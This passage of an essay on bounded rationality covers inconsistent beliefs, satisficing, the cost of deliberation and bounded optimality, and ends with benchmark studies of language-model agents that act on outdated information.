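These beliefs can't all be true, but the questions have no parts in common, so Joe breaks neither rule. Suppose he now asks, as a single question, whether he has to go to the party and when it is. If the party is this week, there are two possible answers about going and seven about the day, which makes 14 combinations. His beliefs rule out 13 and leave "I have to go, and it's on Wednesday".

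He might also ask both what he has to do on Wednesday and when the party is. He would answer that he is free on Wednesday and that the party is on Wednesday. Both questions contain a smaller one, "Do I have to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday?", and he has now answered it both yes and no. The contradiction is blatant, so he has to give up at least one of his answers.

Joe found the contradiction by asking larger questions, without learning anything new about the party. Hoek models many deductions this way, and his model offers three possible reasons why some are hard. The agent may lack a concept needed to ask the question, as an eighteenth-century king could not have asked whether he would avoid a nuclear war. The question may be too big, as the layout of a whole city is for a visitor who knows only a few routes. Or the agent may not realise which question to ask.

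A puzzle that Hoek takes from the psychological literature illustrates the last of these. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86 per cent of people said there was not enough information to tell. The puzzle becomes easy if you ask whether Kate is married. If she is, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married.

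Hoek's rules are precise, and a finite agent could follow them, but they require very little. The traveller's beliefs about her train are like Joe's beliefs about the party, so her contradiction is opaque and she is minimally rational. So is a mathematician whose contradiction would take a century to find. To explain why the traveller owes more, we have to return to how hard it was for her to ask the right question. She had all the concepts, and "Which train is mine, and where does it leave from?" is a small question, so she had much less excuse than the mathematician. This comparison is useful, though it brings back differences of degree. Hoek also says he can't give enough attention there to whether his rules are strong enough to support everyday explanations of behaviour.

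He thinks his account describes ordinary inconsistency better than compartments do. Compartments would let a person believe one thing in one situation and its exact opposite in another. His rules forbid this, and he suspects it happens only in unusual cases such as split brains. But Egan imagines Lewis giving opposite answers about which way the railway runs depending on where he is standing, and that confusion seems too ordinary to need a medical explanation.

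### Trivial consequences and modest authors

The traveller was right not to infer that either her train leaves from platform 9 or Princeton is in France. In 1986, Gilbert Harman argued for the general principle that people should not clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. Cherniak gives the example of someone who infers "p and p" from p, then "p and p, and p", and so on. Each step is sound, but a person could spend a lifetime on such inferences and would probably die early as a result.

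Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe several ways to limit what rationality requires, so that people need not clutter their minds with trivial consequences or avoid contradictions nobody could find. John Broome suggests that failing to believe a consequence is irrational only if the person cares whether it is true, and Kiesewetter suggests that the person must be attending to it. The traveller cares where her train leaves from and is thinking about platforms, so neither condition excuses her. Mark Sainsbury's condition is that the person must recognise the contradiction or consequence. This would excuse the traveller and anyone else who avoided thinking, so it is too lenient for judging actions.

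Sometimes, though, a person recognises a contradiction, cares about it, and still seems rational. David Makinson described such a case, known as the preface paradox, in 1965. In the version in Lai's *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025), Anna has written a history book and, after years of study, believes every claim in it. She also knows that she makes mistakes, so she believes, and writes in the preface, that the book contains at least one false claim. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every claim in the main text is true, the one in the preface is false.

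She seems reasonable because small doubts about each claim accumulate. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and she treats the claims as independent. Her credence that they are all true should then be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she should be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains an error. These credences are coherent, so no bookmaker could use them to guarantee her a loss. The inconsistency appears only when we describe her as believing outright whatever she is very confident of.

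Philosophers disagree about Anna's case. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that John MacFarlane sees a conflict between following one's evidence and being coherent, while Worsnip has argued that Anna's combination of beliefs is not even structurally irrational. Lai holds that no rational beliefs are inconsistent in this case. If Anna's beliefs are in compartments, he argues, the demand for consistency does not cover her, because it applies only to a single system of beliefs that guides everything a person does. If she has a single system, with perfect memory and unlimited computing power, she can survey every claim along with her reasons for it, and she has no good reason to think that any claim is false.

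Neither half of the argument is convincing. If the demand for consistency doesn't apply to Anna, she may be allowed to have inconsistent beliefs, but they still can't all be true. And a perfect memory would not make her evidence perfect. Lai compares her to the author of a book with only two claims, who would be foolish to predict an error while remembering both claims and the reasons for them. But if that author's credence in each claim is 0.99, she should be 98 per cent confident that both are true. Anna has more reason to expect an error because her book makes more claims, however well she remembers them.

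Lai answers this kind of objection by arguing that taking remote possibilities of error seriously leads to scepticism. We could not even rationally believe that a room we have just left still has furniture in it, since a skilled thief might have taken it. But Anna can allow a 1 per cent chance of error in each claim and still believe it. The doubt becomes serious only when she combines hundreds of claims.

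Anna's inconsistency is also unlikely to make her act irrationally. Lai gives an example of an inconsistency that does. He reads an email cancelling afternoon classes because of severe weather, then walks to the gym, which has closed for the same reason. A reminder would have saved both him and the traveller a walk. Reminding Anna of what she wrote in the preface would not stop her from citing individual claims in her lectures or asking readers for corrections, and both make sense given her credences.

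She would get into trouble only if she reasoned from all her claims at once. Suppose her publisher offers a free fact-check, and she declines because she believes each claim is true and concludes that there are no errors to find. For that decision, she should rely on her 95 per cent confidence that there is an error.

Her case is also a problem for Bratman's requirement that people's plans be consistent with all their beliefs. Anna's beliefs cannot all be true, so none of her plans can meet this requirement, not even a plan to catch a train. It would be more sensible to require only that her plans be consistent with the beliefs that bear on them. Her plan to catch a train would then meet the requirement, whatever mistakes she has made about the First World War, while the traveller's plan to catch a train from platform 4 would still fail.

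### When consistency costs accuracy

Removing inconsistencies takes time and may also make an agent's beliefs less accurate. Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that limited agents face a systematic tradeoff between ways of thinking likely to make their beliefs coherent and ways likely to make them accurate.

For example, suppose a courier drives from her depot to a bakery and then to a school, and wants to estimate how long each leg and the whole trip will take. She could make every estimate by dividing the map distance by an average speed. Or she could use the best source she has for each estimate, such as a colleague's advice for the first leg, her own memory for the second, and last month's log for the whole trip. All times in the table are in minutes.

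| | First leg | Second leg | Whole trip | Do the legs add up to the whole? | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 20 | 30 | 50 | yes | 0 |
| One formula | 15 | 20 | 35 | yes | 350 |
| Best source for each | 21 | 28 | 52 | no | 9 |
| Best source for each, then adjusted | 22 | 29 | 51 | yes | 6 |

The formula gives consistent estimates, but they are all badly wrong because it ignores traffic lights. The separate sources give inconsistent estimates, since 21 and 28 add up to 49, not 52, but each is within two minutes of the truth. If these were her only two methods, she would do better to use the separate sources.

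The last row of the table suggests a reply to Thorstad. The courier can close the three-minute gap by adding one minute to her estimate for each leg and subtracting one from her estimate for the whole trip. As long as the true leg times add up to the true trip time, this reduces the sum of her squared errors by exactly 3. So she never has to accept inconsistent estimates for the sake of accuracy, because some consistent set is always more accurate.

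Something similar is true of credences. Joshua, who had a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, would have been more accurate with 0.5 in each, however the coin landed. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends this result to an agent with opinions about countably infinitely many propositions. For a broad class of inaccuracy measures, any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is never less accurate and is more accurate in some possible cases. If the incoherent credences have finite inaccuracy in every case, some coherent alternative is more accurate in all of them.

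Thorstad can accept all of this, because his claim is about ways of thinking and the theorem compares finished sets of credences. The theorem guarantees that a better coherent set exists, but a limited agent still has to find it. The courier can adjust three estimates in her head. If she had hundreds of estimates for routes with shared legs, each adjustment could require changes to several others, and she might gain more accuracy by asking another colleague about the traffic. How much coherence she owes then depends on how much time and effort it would take, and on what else she could do with the time.

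Even if the courier leaves the three-minute gap alone, she can infer from it that at least one of her estimates is wrong. Trpin and Justin used computer simulations to test how well such warnings work. Some of their simulated agents treated a drop in coherence as a sign of error, even when they could not locate the error. This tended to make their beliefs more accurate when the evidence was noisy, but less accurate when the evidence was systematically biased. The courier could be misled in the same way if most of her information came from Sunday drives. A colleague's correct report of Monday traffic would then conflict with her other beliefs, and she might reject it.

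## Spending limited thought well

The courier could keep improving her estimates all morning, but eventually she has to start driving. Traditional economics offers little guidance on when she should stop, because its "economic man" already knows his options and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1955) wanted to replace him with an agent that has only the information and computing power real organisms have.

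### Stopping at good enough

Simon's main simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, instead of giving each its own value. The agent's aspiration level separates the two. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that any offer above $15,000 is satisfactory. The agent picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes, and stops when it finds one. Economists now call this satisficing.

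One complaint is that a seller who would be satisfied with $16,000 would still prefer $25,000. Simon replies that she may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, and so can't compare the two. She needs a price at which to stop, and setting that price is a separate problem. This reply doesn't apply when she has both offers at once, since she would then be foolish to take the lower one.

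Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100. He tested this on just two positions, but he cites later studies that found expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving.

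*From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals, given the conditions and constraints it faces. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A standard method can calculate the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, which is the substantively rational answer to that problem. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities also has a best answer, but with 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare. For problems like this, Simon argues, a theory of rationality should describe efficient ways to find good routes, because prescribing the best route is pointless if nobody can find it.

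If the traveller had followed the crowd to platform 9 without thinking, she would have been substantively rational but not procedurally rational. Simon's substantive standard differs from the one she fails by acting against her own knowledge. Taken literally, his standard depends on no fact about the agent except her goals, so Lois fails it when she unknowingly eats contaminated fish.

### Counting the cost of thinking

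An agent can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop thinking, but judging whether it stopped at the right time requires comparing the benefit of more thought with the time and effort it would take.

Standard expected utility theory leaves out the cost of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose that naming the digit correctly wins her $10, and that computing it would cost $30. The theory requires her to act on every logical consequence of what she knows, including the digit. To comply, she would have to compute it and lose $20, whereas a guess would cost nothing and win her $1 on average. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

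Another statistician, I. J. Good, proposed making that allowance. According to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), he distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" in 1971. He defined type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", so a type II agent would guess the digit.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) works out what such an agent has to weigh. In its example, a computer monitoring an intensive-care patient with breathing problems must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition in question, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that starts at 1 and falls towards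 0 as time passes, and the computer should act when the product is highest. It can also use a stored rule, which is cruder but available at once.

Horvitz describes only the shapes of these curves, so the numbers below are invented. The answer loses a twentieth of its original value each minute in the less urgent case, and half its remaining value every two minutes in the more urgent case.

| Time spent computing | Value of the answer without delay | Value after delay, less urgent | Value after delay, more urgent |
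|---|---|---|---|
| None (stored rule) | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| 2 minutes | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 4 minutes | 80 | 64 | 20 |
| 8 minutes | 90 | 54 | 6 |

In the less urgent case, the computer should stop after four minutes and act on a partial result, even though it would have a better answer after eight. In the more urgent case, it should use the stored rule. Horvitz concludes that even a strict believer in expected utility should sometimes prefer a rule of thumb to the full calculation.

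### Four standards for a limited agent

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards that an agent's designer might aim for. These standards apply differently to the leader of the air patrol. Its radar now shows that one enemy has fled, so it should attack, but it is still defending because of its old count of enemies.

| Standard | What the agent must do | What this means for the leader |
|---|---|---|
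| Perfect rationality | At every instant, act to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has acquired | Switch to an attack as soon as the radar shows the enemy leaving |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the choice that was rational when it began to deliberate | Find the right tactic for the situation at the start, however long this takes |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, find the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action it selects | Recount now only if recounting is worth its cost on this occasion |
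| Bounded optimality | Run a program that does as well as any program its machine could run | Run the program with the highest average score over all the patrols it may fly |

No leader can be perfectly rational in a fight, because choosing an action takes time. Calculative rationality allows for this delay but doesn't limit it, so a chess program can meet the standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. The standard also allows choices based on outdated information. If the leader starts choosing a tactic when there are three enemy aircraft and finishes after one has fled, it can return "defend" and still be calculatively rational.

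Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality. It takes into account the computation needed to recount, but not the computation needed to decide whether to recount. They point out that this decision is often harder than the original one.

Bounded optimality avoids the problem by comparing whole programs. Let **E** be the set of environments an agent may face, each with a probability. An agent function f specifies an action for every possible history of observations, and V(f, **E**) is the average utility that results. A perfectly rational agent has the function

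f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f,

where "argmax" means whichever f makes V highest. Now let M be the agent's machine and L_M the set of programs it can run. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M.

The second definition applies only to programs that the machine can run, and V includes the effects of any delay while they run. At least one program must meet this definition, because a finite machine has only finitely many possible programs, and one or more of them must have the best average result. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which allows about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs.

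The best program depends on the environment. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. The fast one takes two seconds and earns the agent 0.2, the medium one takes five and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes seven and earns 0.7. When the deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best result it has, and earns nothing if no procedure has finished. The table compares a deadline that is known to come at eight seconds with one that is equally likely to come at any time in the first ten.

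| Program | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure is best when the agent knows it has eight seconds, but not when the deadline could come at any time. If the agent uses the medium procedure and the deadline comes at nine seconds, the agent would have earned more with the slow one. The medium procedure was still a reasonable choice, because nobody could have known when the deadline would come.

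Judging a program by a single decision can give absurd results. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman describe an agent that gains $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime and loses $1,000 for getting it wrong. It can also pass, for $1. If the number is prime, the best program for that one question prints "prime" and stops, without doing any arithmetic. One can tell that the program is bad only by looking at how it does on many numbers. Russell and Subramanian add a practical reason to judge programs, since designers control actions only through the programs they write.

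By this standard, the leader's program is at fault because it never recounts. If the leader's machine could run a program that recounts at sensible times and scores higher on average, the leader is not bounded-optimal. Even that program might leave the leader defending for a few seconds after an enemy has fled.

### How often to check an assumption

A simple calculation shows what "sensible times" could mean. Suppose the leader recounts every T seconds, and a designer has to choose T. Each recount loses c points, changes that make the count wrong arrive at an average rate of r per second, and acting on a wrong count loses s points per second. These quantities and their values below are made up for illustration.

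1. The leader pays for one recount every T seconds, so recounting costs c/T per second.
2. If changes are rare, the chance of one during an interval is about rT, and the chance of two is small enough to ignore.
3. A change is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average it comes halfway through. The leader then acts on a wrong count for T/2 seconds and loses sT/2 points.
4. The expected loss from wrong counts is therefore rT × sT/2 per interval, or rsT/2 per second.
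5. The total loss per second is c/T + rsT/2. Its slope with respect to T is −c/T² + rs/2, which is zero when T² = 2c/(rs).

The best interval is therefore about √(2c/(rs)). If c = 2, r = 0.01 and s = 4, this is √(4/0.04) = √100, or 10 seconds.

| Seconds between recounts | Cost of recounting, per second | Loss from wrong counts, per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
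| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the quantities that determine it. If recounting takes four times as much effort, the leader should wait only twice as long between recounts.

The calculation assumes that changes arrive at random and at a steady rate, that a second change never makes the old count correct again, and that recounting is instant and always accurate. It also assumes that a change is unlikely between one recount and the next. Here the chance is about 10 per cent, and the approximation is close to the exact answer of 10.35 seconds. It fails if changes are frequent. The formula always gives a shorter interval between recounts as r rises, but a fresh count stays correct for only 1/r seconds on average, so it can't save more than s/r points. If changes came three times a second, a recount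 would save at most 1.33 points and lose 2. The leader should then stop recounting and find a way to choose its tactics without knowing the number of aircraft.

The most important assumption is that nothing alerts the leader to a change. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification does alert the leader, by deleting the subtask when a fact the count depends on changes. Suppose the leader loses 0.1 points per second by keeping the necessary records. It would then recount only when something had changed, losing another 0.02 points per second. The total loss of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.40 it loses with the best fixed interval. If keeping the records lost it more than 0.38 points per second, the fixed interval would be better.

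### Whether deciding how much to think leads to a regress

The leader has to decide whether to attack. It could first decide whether to recount, and before that, how long to spend deciding whether to recount. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes this as a hierarchy of decision problems. Any reason to add the second problem to the first seems to be an equally good reason to add a third, and so on without end. If the leader had to solve them all before acting, it would never act.

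Horvitz concedes the point in a footnote, saying that designers will have to limit this higher-level effort by experience or rules of thumb. The checking example suggests that such a limit may do little harm, even if it looks arbitrary. Suppose the designer overestimates the rate of change by a factor of four. The leader would recount every 5 seconds instead of every 10 and lose 0.50 points per second instead of 0.40. An underestimate by the same factor would lead to an interval of 20 seconds and the same loss. Correcting either mistake would save 0.10 points per second, so a better estimate isn't worthwhile if making it uses up more than that. Mistakes can do much more harm in other problems. For example, a driver who misjudges how often to look at the road by a factor of four could be killed.

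It took a calculation to find out how little was at stake, but the designer can do it once, before the patrol, and give the leader a timer. If the designer's work is equivalent to losing 1,000 points and it saves 0.10 points per second of flying, the savings will make up for the loss after 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

The view of rationality in Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) fits this reply. On what he calls the thin conception, an agent is rational if it acts and deliberates in the way that best promotes what is good for it. The probabilities and utilities used to assess the agent may be its own or the assessor's. The assessor judges whether a way of proceeding is the best the agent can do, given its limits and an assumption about what is good for it. The leader can meet that standard without having worked out that it does. Icard says that rationality is partly a matter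 of knowing when to bypass costly thinking, and an agent can rely on a timer or a habit for that knowledge.

Icard also thinks that what an agent ought to do should stay close to what it can do. Bounded optimality achieves this in one sense, since the agent's machine can run the best program. But the agent may be unable to find that program, and so may its designer, who would have to search through 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs in the chess example. Russell and Subramanian find provably best programs only for very simple agents, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for more complex ones.

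Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They show how to build such a program without deciding in advance how long it should think. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. When a signal marks the deadline, it acts on that answer. In the example with three procedures, this program, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadlines does on the original machine. If there is no deadline but an answer loses value steadily as the program thinks, the program also needs a threshold for how good an answer must be before it stops. They call this threshold the aspiration level,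 a term borrowed from Simon.

Thorstad answers that the problems in the hierarchy are separate. Whether to attack and whether to recount are different questions, and each can have a right answer even if the agent never considers the levels above it. He adds that people may face only the first few levels, because they can't act on considerations at higher levels. They may also manage their thinking largely by feeling, without calculation. A traveller who feels uneasy as she walks towards platform 4 might stop to check without estimating the value of checking.

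So the regress shows that an agent can't settle every question about how to think by thinking about it first. It doesn't confirm Savage's fear that the idea of a best amount of thought is contradictory.

### When a good procedure leads to a bad action

Suppose the leader recounts every 10 seconds, and an enemy flees 3 seconds after a recount. The leader then keeps defending for 7 seconds when it should attack, and loses 28 points. If no better program is available, the leader is following the best policy it could have, even though it is acting against its own knowledge.

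Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality, and illustrates it with someone booking a hotel for a conference. She plans to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes over an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method is sensible, but she would probably change her booking if someone pointed out the two rooms to her.

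The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox, writing in 1921 that the rational thing to do is to be irrational when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth. Thorstad discusses three ways to avoid saying this.

One view is that an action is rational if the procedure that produced it was rational. Thorstad finds this view in Simon's definition of procedural rationality. If satisficing was a rational way to choose a hotel, then the booking was rational too. Thorstad objects that this view counts too many actions as rational, and he illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. It may be rational to let most quick answers stand, since checking them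 all would take too long, but it doesn't follow that "10 cents" is a rational answer. People generally withdraw it once they see the mistake.

Another way is to lower the standard for actions, so that a satisfactory action counts as rational even if a better one is available. Michael Slote defends a view like this. He imagines a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk, and he holds that she has done nothing wrong. Thorstad finds it hard to see how she could rationally turn the money down, since she could at least give it to charity. Simon's defence of satisficing wouldn't justify her choice either, because it relied on better offers being hard to find.

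Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately, and by the highest standard. The hotel guest chose rationally when she decided to satisfice and irrationally when she booked the room. Satisficing spares her effort, which counts in favour of the method but doesn't make the room any better. In the same way, the leader is rational to use its timer but irrational to spend those seven seconds defending. These judgements don't contradict each other, because one is about the method of deciding and the other is about the resulting action.

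This is the most convincing of the three answers, and it fits what the examples of Bratman's theatregoer and the traveller suggested about good habits and bad actions. One of Thorstad's arguments for it is weaker. He describes a mother so busy with urgent problems that she borrows too much and her family loses its home. He argues that her family can blame her, so she must have acted irrationally. But if she was managing her attention as well as anyone could, it is far from clear that they should blame her. We can call the loan a mistake by her own standards without blaming her.

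His standard for actions must also be applied carefully. If the hotel guest had stopped searching before she reached the $100 room, she would have made the same poor booking without acting against anything she knew. Her booking is irrational in the traveller's sense only because she saw the better room and could have compared the two in a moment.

The same distinction matters for an agent with almost no memory. Halpern and colleagues describe a world that is either good or bad and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching each round. The agent can play safe, which earns nothing, or take a risk, which gains a point in a good world and loses one in a bad one. It never sees its score. Each time it takes the risk, it gets one of four signals. Signal 1 comes 40 per cent of the time in a good world and 10 per cent in a bad one, and the figures for signal 4 are reversed.

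The agent is a finite automaton, a machine that remembers only which of a few numbered states it is in. In state 0 it plays safe, but it occasionally moves to state 1 to test the world again. In every other state it takes the risk, moves up a state on signal 1 if it can, moves down a state on signal 4, and ignores the other two signals. The first two rows of the table follow from the signal probabilities for an automaton that starts in its top state. The last row gives the results of the researchers' experiments.

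| | 2 states | 5 states |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds before it plays safe, if the world has just turned bad | 2.5 | 12 |
| Average rounds before it plays safe by mistake, if the world stays good | 10 | 1,120 |
| Average score per round | more than 0.15 | more than 0.4 |

An agent that always knew the state of the world would average 0.5. The larger automaton comes close, even though it keeps taking losing risks for about 12 rounds after the world turns bad. The smaller one stops much sooner, but a single misleading signal is enough to make it play safe in a good world, and then it earns nothing until it tests the world again.

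How firmly an automaton should hold a conclusion depends on whether the world can change. Halpern and colleagues also describe earlier work by Andrea Wilson, in which the world stays the same and the agent makes one decision at the end. The best small automaton in that setting hardly ever leaves either of its two end states. Two such automata can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if one starts a step closer to an end state and early signals push it in. In a changing world, such an automaton would do badly because it would keep acting on a conclusion that was no longer true.

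Halpern and colleagues conclude that behaviour which looks irrational can be a rational response to limited resources. This is true of the five-state automaton, which ignores nothing it knows during its 12 bad rounds because its only record of the signals is its current state. But the leader has the radar report, so its seven seconds of defending are irrational, however good its timer is.

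## Language-model agents that do not act on what they know

Language models are harder to inspect than the leader's program, where anyone who can read the code can see that it has the radar report in memory and uses the old count instead. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. It becomes an agent when another program carries out the actions it writes, such as running a command or buying a ticket. Its nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account as it writes. The window often contains a whole conversation, so it can hold both old and new information, as the traveller's memory held both the departures board and the announcement.

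Researchers have measured two failures in these agents. First, an agent may act on an assumption that is out of date because something has changed, as the traveller and the leader did. Second, an agent may have the right information but not act on it, whether or not anything has changed.

### A cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice when something a user told them has stopped being true. In one example, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later, he says he has broken his leg playing basketball. He doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should realise that he can't ride a bicycle.

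The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which human experts checked. Each hides two such conversations among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In some scenarios a single fact changes, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does. Chao and colleagues put three requests to each model, in separate runs:

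- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle, since he rides it every day
- an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg

The table gives the percentage of good answers for some of the systems. In each pair, the first figure is for scenarios where a single fact changes, and the second is for scenarios where one change undermines another fact.

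| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without added memory. It answered the direct question correctly in 92 per cent of the single-fact scenarios but handled the ordinary request well in only 71 per cent. So in at least 21 per cent of the scenarios, it could say that the old fact was out of date but did not use this in its advice, much like the traveller who can say which platform her train leaves from but does not act on it.

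The false-premise scores are lower but harder to interpret. If a user says he cycles every day, that is the assistant's newest evidence on the subject, and his leg may have healed. An assistant that goes along with him may be trusting him, though it would do better to ask. Some scenarios are also ambiguous. In one, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland, and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark counts the user as having moved away, but the user could be on holiday.

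Many assistants also keep notes on past conversations and search them before answering. LightMem, the best existing note-keeping system in the test, raised GPT-4o mini's overall score only from 8.7 to 17.8 per cent. Its searches found the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the direct questions, but it still answered more than half of those wrongly. Chao and colleagues traced much of the problem to how LightMem handled new evidence when it arrived. Its search for related notes found the outdated note in 60.5 per cent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 per cent of those outdated notes for revision. The old and new notes then both stayed in memory, as the two platform numbers would in a truth maintenance system with no rule for choosing between them.

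Chao and colleagues built a system, CUPMEM, to make that choice. Whenever new evidence arrives, a language model decides whether to keep each related note, retire it, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. Soar similarly removes a subtask when the facts behind it change, but it uses recorded reasons rather than a model's judgement to determine what depends on what. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's score to 68.0 per cent, mostly through gains on the first two kinds of request. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so retiring a stale note did not ensure that the new fact would affect the plan.

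### Old answers with the new one still readable

A model that gives an outdated answer may have lost track of the update, or it may still have it but fail to use it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, looked inside several models to find out which. In a typical test, a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and the model has to give the current preference.

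Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on long texts in which nothing changed. Its accuracy fell as the number of updates grew, even when the texts did not get longer. Of its 333 wrong answers in these tests, 331 were earlier values of the right variable.

Guo and colleagues then used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They trained the probe on some dialogues and tested it on others, with 21 possible values. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. With randomly shuffled labels, the figures were between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent. The current value was slightly harder to read when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly.

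Guo and colleagues explain these errors in terms of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. When Qwen answered wrongly, the old values' share of the attention was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. They also describe a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of the attention. If the current value gets twice as much attention as each old one, this model is twice as likely to copy it as any particular old value.

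| Number of old values | Chance of copying the current value | Chance of copying some old value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% |

With eight old values, the simplified model usually gives an outdated answer, although the current value is as easy to find as before. Crowding is probably only part of the explanation, because the current value is still twice as likely as any single old one, and a model that always gave its most likely answer would be right every time. Guo and colleagues also show that a value that appears later in the text does not always get more attention, so an old value can be more likely than the current one.

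To test whether attention affects the answer, researchers increased the model's attention to the current value and reduced its attention to the old ones. For comparison, they added a reminder of the current value just before the question.

| Model | Correct at first | After redirecting attention | After a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
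| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |

Neither method is a ready-made fix, because a separate program first has to identify the current value. A reminder corrected nearly all of Qwen's and Mistral's errors, as it would the traveller's. Llama 3.1 8B still answered wrongly about a third of the time, even with the right answer stated just before the question, so its errors are hard to compare with those of a person who has merely failed to connect two facts.

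Larger models remain accurate after more updates. When a variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues then gave two stronger models logs of 2,048 operations, such as the movements of parcels around a warehouse, and asked for the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though 9 of Opus's responses reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they could read the final state directly.

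The errors on the long logs resemble the chess player's more than the traveller's. Everything the models need is in the log, but they sometimes have to follow a long chain of moves to find a parcel. The results do not show that the models worked out the right answer and then ignored it.

### Plans that stop working

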